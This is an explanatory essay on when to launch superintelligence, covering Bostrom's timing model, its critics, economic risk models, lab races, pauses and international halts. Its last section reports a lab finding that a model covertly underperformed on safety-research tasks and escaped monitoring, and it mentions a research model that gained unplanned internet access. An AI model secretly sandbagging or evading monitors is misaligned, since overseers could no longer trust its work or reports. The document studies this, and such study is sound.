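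People alive today gain from the faster schedule because they would get life-extending medicine ten years sooner. But with a background hazard of 0.1% a year, that schedule would lower humanity's chance of survival from about 83% to 74%. Reaching the same pause sooner would raise that chance only if safety work in those ten years lowered the risk by less than about 0.3% a year.

Better information can also change the best launch date. Bostrom adds safety tests to his model. More dangerous AIs are more likely to fail them, so developers can launch early after good results and wait after bad ones. The tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results. In one scenario, testing raises the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and lowers the average launch risk from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortens the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years, while the risk rises from 15.4% to 16.9%.

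The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is old, ill or very poor has less to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off therefore favors an earlier date. Better ordinary medicine would favor a later date, because people would be less likely to die while waiting for safer AI. In a scenario with a 50% launch risk, cutting everyone's yearly risk of death to 1 in 1,400 lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3 years.

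### Objections and replies

Bostrom originally planned to work out the best date for minimizing existential risk as well. In an introductory note to the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he writes that he left this "for future work (which might never get done)." He also states in the paper that its results don't by themselves support any particular policy.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that these disclaimers let Bostrom promote a reckless conclusion without defending it. He calls this a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for choosing to publish this analysis before one that includes future generations.

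Häggström also objects that most of the analysis measures people's well-being and ignores their other preferences, such as his own concern for future generations. He doubts that an ordinary person would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect of living to 1,000. He adds that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. Requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should consent before anyone takes such a risk.

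Jan Kulveit made a similar point in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said that the patient's wishes matter in a real operation, and that many people want their children to have happy lives or don't want the world to end. Bostrom replied that concern for children is a reason to wait, but concern for aging parents is a reason to hurry. He agreed that not wanting the world to end is a real preference, but said it belonged in the analysis he had set aside. He also said that working out the consequences of a choice is useful no matter who should make it, just as a patient who has the final say still needs to know the odds.

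Another commenter, Oliver Habryka, argued that by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled humanity's future on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the perspective as a complete moral view, but that it may be part of a more plausible one and is worth studying separately. He added that governments behave more as if they cared only about their present citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed that they don't care equally, but said that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

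One commenter calculated how long people would delay launching advanced AI if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy to make humanity's future safer. If the launch risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months. This would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%, and they would still expect to live about 1,000 years. The same sacrifice would delay the launch by at least four years in every case the commenter tested, so Bostrom's short delays depend on giving future generations almost no weight.

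Other commenters questioned the benefits. One asked why everyone should expect to receive the new treatments. If only one person in a hundred did, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 54 years instead of 1,400, and the 97% threshold would drop to about 25%. Others asked why Bostrom hadn't estimated the chance of extending life without superintelligence, or considered freezing people in the hope of reviving them later. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would justify waiting longer, but noted that longevity research has been slow and few people choose to be frozen.

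In the model, the AI gets safer each year, so a three-year wait becomes a two-year wait a year later, and then a one-year wait. The objection that people would postpone the launch forever, because each year's population would calculate the same delay again, was therefore less convincing.

### How much risk a planner would accept for growth

Economists have also asked how much extinction risk a planner should accept for the wealth AI could bring. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones models a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. According to Bostrom, the best running time depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, add that it also depends on whether utility has an upper limit.

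To see why, consider a simplified case in which AI would immediately make everyone ten times richer but pose a one-time risk of extinction. The table shows the largest risk worth taking, calculated with the utility function and present-day consumption from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. In the last column, AI also doubles the remaining life expectancy of people alive today. These figures are illustrative and don't come from Jones.

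| Utility curvature γ | Tenfold wealth | Unlimited wealth | Tenfold wealth and twice as many years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | Any risk below 100% | 76% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 33% | 63% |
| 2 | 10% | 11% | 55% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 51% |

When γ is 3, people are already so close to the upper limit on utility that even unlimited wealth is worth only a 1.2% risk. But longer lives give them more years to enjoy what they have, so the acceptable risk rises to 51%. Jones similarly finds that a planner will accept far more risk if AI also reduces mortality. Bostrom's thresholds are so high because nearly all the benefit he considers comes from longer life.

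In Jones's model, the extinction risk comes from running the AI, so humanity is safe once the planner switches it off. The planner can build up some wealth and then stop, or never start. Both options are much more attractive than forgoing AI in Binder's model, where humanity eventually dies out unless somebody launches an AI successfully.

Growiec and Prettner are more cautious in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They consider AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, and expect it to raise economic growth toward 20–30% a year, the historical growth rate of computing power. They find that if the resulting extinction risk can't be reduced to zero, a planner with realistic risk aversion may prefer not to develop the AI at all. Only unbounded utility, which requires γ to be 1 or less, can reverse this result.

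Their main scenarios concern an AI takeover, a danger that the planner avoids by not developing the AI. Rejecting even a small risk makes sense if life without AI is safe, but much less sense if it isn't. Suppose AI would bring no extra wealth and would only end a background hazard h. A planner who discounts the future by ρ a year should launch it if the risk is below

h/(h + ρ)

With a 2% discount rate, the limit is 4.8% for a background hazard of 0.1% and 33% for a hazard of 1%. As the discount rate approaches zero, it approaches 100%, as in Binder's model. A planner should therefore accept some launch risk whenever AI would end other existential dangers, even if γ is high enough to make the extra wealth nearly worthless.

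### Learning whether the technology is dangerous

These models assume that the planner knows the risk. Acemoglu and Lensman consider a planner who doesn't know whether a new technology will cause a disaster, but becomes more confident that it won't as time passes without one. Suppose the technology initially has a 50% chance of being dangerous and, if it is, the disaster occurs at a constant rate of 10% per year. The chance that the technology is dangerous falls to 27% after ten years without a disaster, and to about 5% after thirty.

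The planner can introduce the technology in some parts of the economy before others. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors that have adopted the new technology can't go back to the old one. The best plan is therefore to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and, under reasonable conditions, to expand slowly at first and faster later.

Faster improvement in a technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster improvement makes early adoption more dangerous. It also means that delay loses a smaller share of the technology's value, because more of that value lies in the future. If the benefits grow by 2% a year and the planner discounts them by 4% a year, a ten-year delay loses about 18% of their total value, compared with about 5% if they grow by 3.5%.

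Faster growth can still favor earlier adoption at first, because a faster-growing technology pulls ahead of the old one sooner. The result favoring slower adoption assumes that the damage after a disaster would exceed the technology's benefits.

In this model, only sectors that use the new technology suffer damage, so not adopting it is safe and delay does little harm. If the old technology left people exposed to a background hazard that the new one could remove, each year of delay would also prolong that exposure, and it could be best to adopt faster.

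The planner also learns as much whether or not anyone uses the technology. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish this "learning by waiting" from "learning by doing," in which people discover a technology's effects by using it more widely. Some side effects may appear only after people have used a technology widely for a long time, so neither waiting nor wider use is enough alone to reveal them.

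Learning by doing favors small, early deployments, but it is also risky if people can't undo an expansion, as Koh and Sanguanmoo assume. Expanding more slowly lets people stop at a lower level if they get bad news. For AI, this works only if there are warning signs before the danger becomes catastrophic.

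## What follows for slowing or speeding AI

Models of the best launch date usually assume that a single planner decides. In reality, several companies and governments each partly control the pace, and "slowing AI" can mean policies with quite different effects.

### Four ways to slow down

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results apply to a slowdown across the whole economy. Such a slowdown makes survival more likely only if growth is already above the safest rate.

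Slowing AI alone is different from slowing all growth, because medicine, diplomacy and most other work continue. The world loses only what better AI would have added to them. A result about sector-neutral growth therefore can't show that slowing AI is dangerous or that speeding it up is safe. Slowing AI lowers total risk only if a year of delay removes more danger from AI than it adds from other sources.

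Bostrom's calculations of the best launch date apply most directly to a pause before deployment, in which developers build a system and hold it back while they test it. The simplest calculations assume all the danger comes at launch, but some can come earlier. For example, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

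An indefinite halt to AI development lasts until people agree that it is safe to continue. It resembles stagnation, but the result that stagnation makes catastrophe certain doesn't apply directly, because only AI stops and other technologies could still make the world safer or more dangerous. *Deconfusing Pauses*, an EA Forum post, points out that people often confuse a long moratorium with measures that slow AI down. A slowdown can be useful even if it gains only a few months, while a moratorium has to last as long as building the technology would be too dangerous.

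### What a year of delay gains and costs

The usual argument for delaying AI is that safety researchers would have more time to work before anyone builds a dangerous system. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) starts from a guess that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of safety research lowers that chance by about one percentage point. Ord's estimates imply that a year of waiting adds only about 0.003 percentage points of risk from nuclear war and environmental damage.

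The same paper gives a stronger reason to hurry, which is that a well-behaved superintelligence could help people survive other technologies they may invent, such as engineered organisms. If Ord's figure for engineered pandemics is included, a year of waiting adds nearly 0.04 percentage points of risk. Delay would still lower the total risk unless the one-point guess for safety research were more than 27 times too high. That is a wide margin, but nobody has measured the one-point figure, and the comparison assumes that everyone waits.

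Slower AI development would also give institutions more time to respond to each new system before the next one arrives. In the earlier model of delayed safeguards, this lowers total risk only if unguarded technologies make one another more dangerous. Slower development could also help if governments used the extra time to prepare safeguards in advance.

### Stored-up computing power

Companies may keep adding chips during a pause and then develop AI faster when it ends, which researchers call a hardware overhang. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months regardless of what the lab does, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. After a one-year pause, a lab that returned to its usual division of computing power would therefore resume research at twice its original speed.

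The table applies those assumptions to the period in the scenario between AI that automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts, which would normally take 18 months.

| Length of pause at the start | Development time afterward | Delay in reaching the final model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 months | None |
| 6 months | 14.4 months | 2.4 months |
| 12 months | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
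| 24 months | 6.5 months | 12.5 months |

A one-year pause delays the final model by only about five months, and people have less time to react to warning signs once development resumes. But by then the lab has an extra year of safety research.

Which effect is larger depends on the pace exponent ζ. Suppose the pause makes the lab reach a certain level of capability Δ months later than it otherwise would. Let σ be the monthly rate at which safety research lowers the hazard, and let γ here be the monthly rate at which growing computing power speeds up research. (This γ has nothing to do with utility curvature.) The pause multiplies the transition risk at that level by

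e^((γ(ζ − 1) − σ)Δ)

so it lowers the risk if

ζ < 1 + σ/γ

In Gan's scenario, σ is 8.6% a month and γ is 5.8%, so the limit is about 2.5. If safety research were half as productive, the limit would be about 1.7. State risk always falls in this calculation, because the lab knows more about safety and spends less time at each level.

A faster restart isn't inevitable. After a year's pause, a lab in Gan's scenario could follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. Limiting research when the pause ends would therefore preserve the full year of delay and leave more computing power for safety work. Companies might also buy fewer chips during a pause if they couldn't use them to train better models. The overhang is a strong objection to a pause that ends without limits, but a much weaker one to a planned restart.

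### Races between companies

A company that slows down may lose to a less careful rival. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at a wide range of mental work. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, and spending on safety lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

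Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI safer or more dangerous depends on the number of firms. The effect reverses at the critical number described earlier, above which firms race at an expected loss. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a similar "suicide region," where competition pushes firms to deploy AI as fast as possible despite expected losses, and proposes legal liability as a deterrent.

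Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate. Catastrophe is possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. A firm may hold back because it knows its rival also wants to survive, and because speeding up would start a race both would regret.

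In one example, safety advances at half the firms' top speed. If the hazard from racing is less than 0.5 per unit of time, the firms can't sustain restraint, because the extra profits from racing outweigh the danger. Between 0.5 and 1, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects the other to do. Above 1, a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, so a permanent race is no longer stable.

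Faster safety research makes restraint easier here, because firms give up less growth by staying within the limit. If safety advances at 90% of top speed, the two thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Secrecy makes restraint harder in the middle range, since a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices.

These results differ partly because firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can watch and respond to each other, while those in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model choose once. Real companies respond to one another, but they can't fully see what their rivals are building.

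*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much a common speed limit could achieve. In the model, three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe caused by any of them ruins all three. A lab that speeds up endangers its rivals too, but considers only its own possible loss. Speeding up also improves its chance of winning, but nobody's chance improves if all three speed up together.

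| Arrangement | Share of computing power for capability research | Time to the final model | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab nearly stops research and the others respond | 35% at the other two | Differs by lab | 57% |
| Best common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Labs choose separately, but arriving first brings no advantage | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
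| Best common rule for the labs' joint interests | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers cumulative risk by at least 0.083, whereas a reduction of 0.0025 is enough under the common rule. One careful lab achieves only about a quarter of the improvement it could if the other labs had to follow.

The extremely slow common pace depends on the assumption that safety research keeps reducing the danger at a steady rate for nearly six years. If safety research achieved nothing, a lower research share would only expose people to each AI model for longer, so the labs wouldn't choose it and a common rule wouldn't require it. The benefit of coordination also depends on how dangerous racing is. If racing carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the common rule lowers the risk to 3.8%, so coordination still helps but prevents far fewer catastrophes. Because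 Gan sets the strength of competition to produce the assumed racing speed, his model can't show that competition makes real companies hurry.

Requiring more safety work without limiting speed reduces the risk much less in this scenario. If every lab has to put 25% of its computing power into safety instead of 5%, the labs respond by raising their research share from 50% to 75%. The risk falls only to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also sets the pace. Gan makes a similar point about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for internal controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI.

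Economic growth might eventually weaken the race to develop AI. In the unfinished draft *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), two teams compete, and the loser gets a smaller share of the resulting wealth. As in the Kuznets-curve models, the teams care more about safety as they get richer, so they eventually stop racing. This differs from the earlier example of two rival countries, where losing became worse as fast as survival became more valuable.

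But competing teams may stop too late. In one of Currie's examples with a small gap between the teams, the race leaves a 25% chance of survival, while a planner would stop early enough to keep it at 67%. A larger lead helps because the leader can be more careful without fear of being overtaken.

### When only one country slows down

A country that limits its own AI labs may fall behind another. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

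*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) considers a country that starts six months behind the leader and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs twelve months to catch up. The leader can therefore pause for longer than its six-month lead suggests, but the pause is still short.

Careful rules in one country can make the world less safe. In Gan's scenario, a monthly limit on the risk from the leading country's labs lowers the chance that those labs cause a catastrophe but raises the chance worldwide. The limit slows them mainly near the end, when the follower can catch up at a dangerous stage. Gan also assumes that the follower's safety research is only half as productive as the leader's.

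If both countries pause, neither concedes the lead, but each has a reason to cheat. The longer the pause lasts, the more chips a country has for a secret attempt to move ahead, and the less time the other has to respond. In Gan's example, the follower could reach the leader's level in twelve months if it started cheating at the beginning of the pause, but in less than six months if it started two years later.

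Both countries therefore need ever closer monitoring, and after about 19 months it costs more than cooperation is worth to them. Halving the cost of monitoring delays that point to about 32 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start. These dates depend on made-up national payoffs, but they show why an agreement that works in its first year may fail in its third, and why cheaper inspections could matter as much as the initial promise to stop.

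### Do longer pauses bring rising or falling returns?

A short pause may be a good compromise if most of the benefit of pausing comes early, but it may achieve very little if the benefit comes late. Wei Dai and MacAskill discussed this online after MacAskill asked whether Wei Dai thought smaller pauses had hardly any effect.

Wei Dai gave three reasons why the later part of a pause might be more valuable than the earlier part. Humanity may have to solve several problems, and solving only some of them may not be enough. Enhancing human intelligence could produce new generations of much more able researchers. And people might make a wise decision about AI only after enough intellectual progress, which would make the last step toward that point extremely valuable.

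Wei Dai illustrated the first reason with a formula for the chance of success after a pause of length t:

f(t) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + t/10)

The chance of solving a single problem, f(t), starts at 50%, and the remaining chance of failure halves every ten units of time. If humanity has to solve four such problems independently, the chance of solving all four is f(t)⁴. The table treats the units as years and adds a case with ten problems.

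| Length of pause | One problem | Four problems | Ten problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% | 6% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% | 26% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% | 52% |
| 40 years | 97% | 88% | 73% |

With one problem, each decade adds less than the one before. With four problems, the returns rise for ten years and then fall. With ten problems, they rise for about 23 years. In general, the returns rise until the chance of failing at any given problem drops below one divided by the number of problems.

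Short pauses look better in Gan's scenario. He chose its numbers so that a one-year pause at the start, with computing power held fixed, would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The same formula gives 18% for a two-year pause and about 8% for a three-year pause. In this scenario, safety research reduces every danger at once, so even partial progress helps. Which picture is more accurate depends on whether safety is mostly one problem that researchers can gradually reduce or a set of separate problems, any of which could ruin the outcome.

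The timing of a pause matters too. A participant in a related discussion thought a pause soon after GPT-4's release in 2023 would have achieved almost nothing. They also suggested that, for the same total delay, slowing down might be better than stopping, because researchers could fix problems as they appeared in new systems.

MacAskill suggested, among other things, getting AI to work on the hardest problems months earlier than it otherwise would and making sure leaders listened to the results. If that worked, even a short delay could be very productive. Wei Dai objected that people have only their own judgment to assess progress on these problems, and that AI may find it easier to produce convincing answers than correct ones. More research time would then make people more confident without making them safer.

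### The case for a halt with no fixed end

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue in detail for a long halt. They think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe, and that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify stopping. In their view, a five-year pause might greatly reduce the risk, but nobody can be confident it would be enough.

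Under the proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs using more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. The coalition would have to approve and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Inspectors would locate AI chips and check how their owners use them, and anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI systems.

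The proposal would also restrict research on better training methods, though Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes the upper limit of computation to train today could be trained with the lower limit in a little over four years. A halt that limited only chips would therefore weaken every year, and eventually ordinary computers might be enough to train such a model.

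Scher and colleagues want the halt to start before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterward governments would also have to control how people run it. They suggest ending the halt only when safety researchers have a record of success over several years, experts agree that their methods would work for superintelligence, and a cautious, internationally monitored project is ready to proceed.

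If the only goal is human survival, even a very long halt could be worthwhile. With a background hazard of 0.04% a year, the simple timing rule would justify waiting up to about 240 years to lower the launch risk from 10% to 1%. This assumes that the halt holds and other dangers don't grow. It also leaves out the people who would die before AI could help them.

The more immediate worry is that the halt could fail. The proposal lets countries keep their chips, so a country that left the agreement might move quickly toward superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say that dismantling the chips and the factories that make them could make that take a decade or more, but they chose the milder approach as a political compromise. They also accept that leaders might have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of ending the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

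Proponents of the halt acknowledge that their plan could help authoritarian governments by centralizing AI infrastructure and tracking researchers. They reply that a race could leave control of superintelligence with fewer than a dozen people. That is a reason to fear the race, but it doesn't show that governments would give up their new powers when the halt ended.

### What the evidence from 2026 shows about the lag

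Recent measurements suggest that institutions have little time to respond. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the length of task AI can complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. They measure a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to do it. At that rate, the length would grow about a hundredfold in the two years a government might take to pass a law. But most of the tasks involve software, and the ability to complete longer tasks doesn't translate directly into a higher chance of catastrophe.

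AI also seems to be speeding up its own development. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing roughly twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI itself probably accounts for most of the increase. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

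Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. We can't tell from one company's recent progress whether that will happen, but that progress makes a fixed delay more worrying, because each month of delay now covers more progress than it did in 2024.

Companies can respond much faster than governments. OpenAI's training pause lasted eleven days, during which the length of tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, would have grown by about 7%. *Managing frontier AI risk* says the company now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before staff can use a research model, and another before release. It says its stricter requirements are slowing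 releases.

This is evidence that a lab can stop and change its procedures after noticing a problem. It can't show how long OpenAI would take to notice a subtler problem, whether the new safeguards are sufficient, or whether competitors would stop too. The pause was also far shorter than those in Gan's scenarios, so it is weak evidence of whether a company could hold back for a year while rivals continued.

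AI might shorten the lag by speeding up safety research as much as it speeds up everything else, but some evidence suggests it won't. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Safety researchers need good tests and sound judgment about problems that have no known answer to check against, so progress in coding may help them less than it helps people who build more capable models. But much safety work is also coding, and should benefit from the same progress.

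*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports a more direct problem. GPT-6 Astra completed about 16% of the graded items in a set of coding tasks when the instructions presented the work as capabilities research, but only about 10% when they presented matched tasks as safety research. The model didn't disclose that it was doing worse work, and OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the underperformance. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

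The experiment covered one model and a limited set of tasks, so it can't show that this gap applies everywhere. If the gap did apply everywhere and AI did all the research, safety work would accomplish about five-eighths as much as capabilities work for the same effort. The gap was associated with the model's ethical doubts about some of the tasks, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of those cases. But a lab that relied on such a model could believe its safety research was keeping pace when it wasn't.
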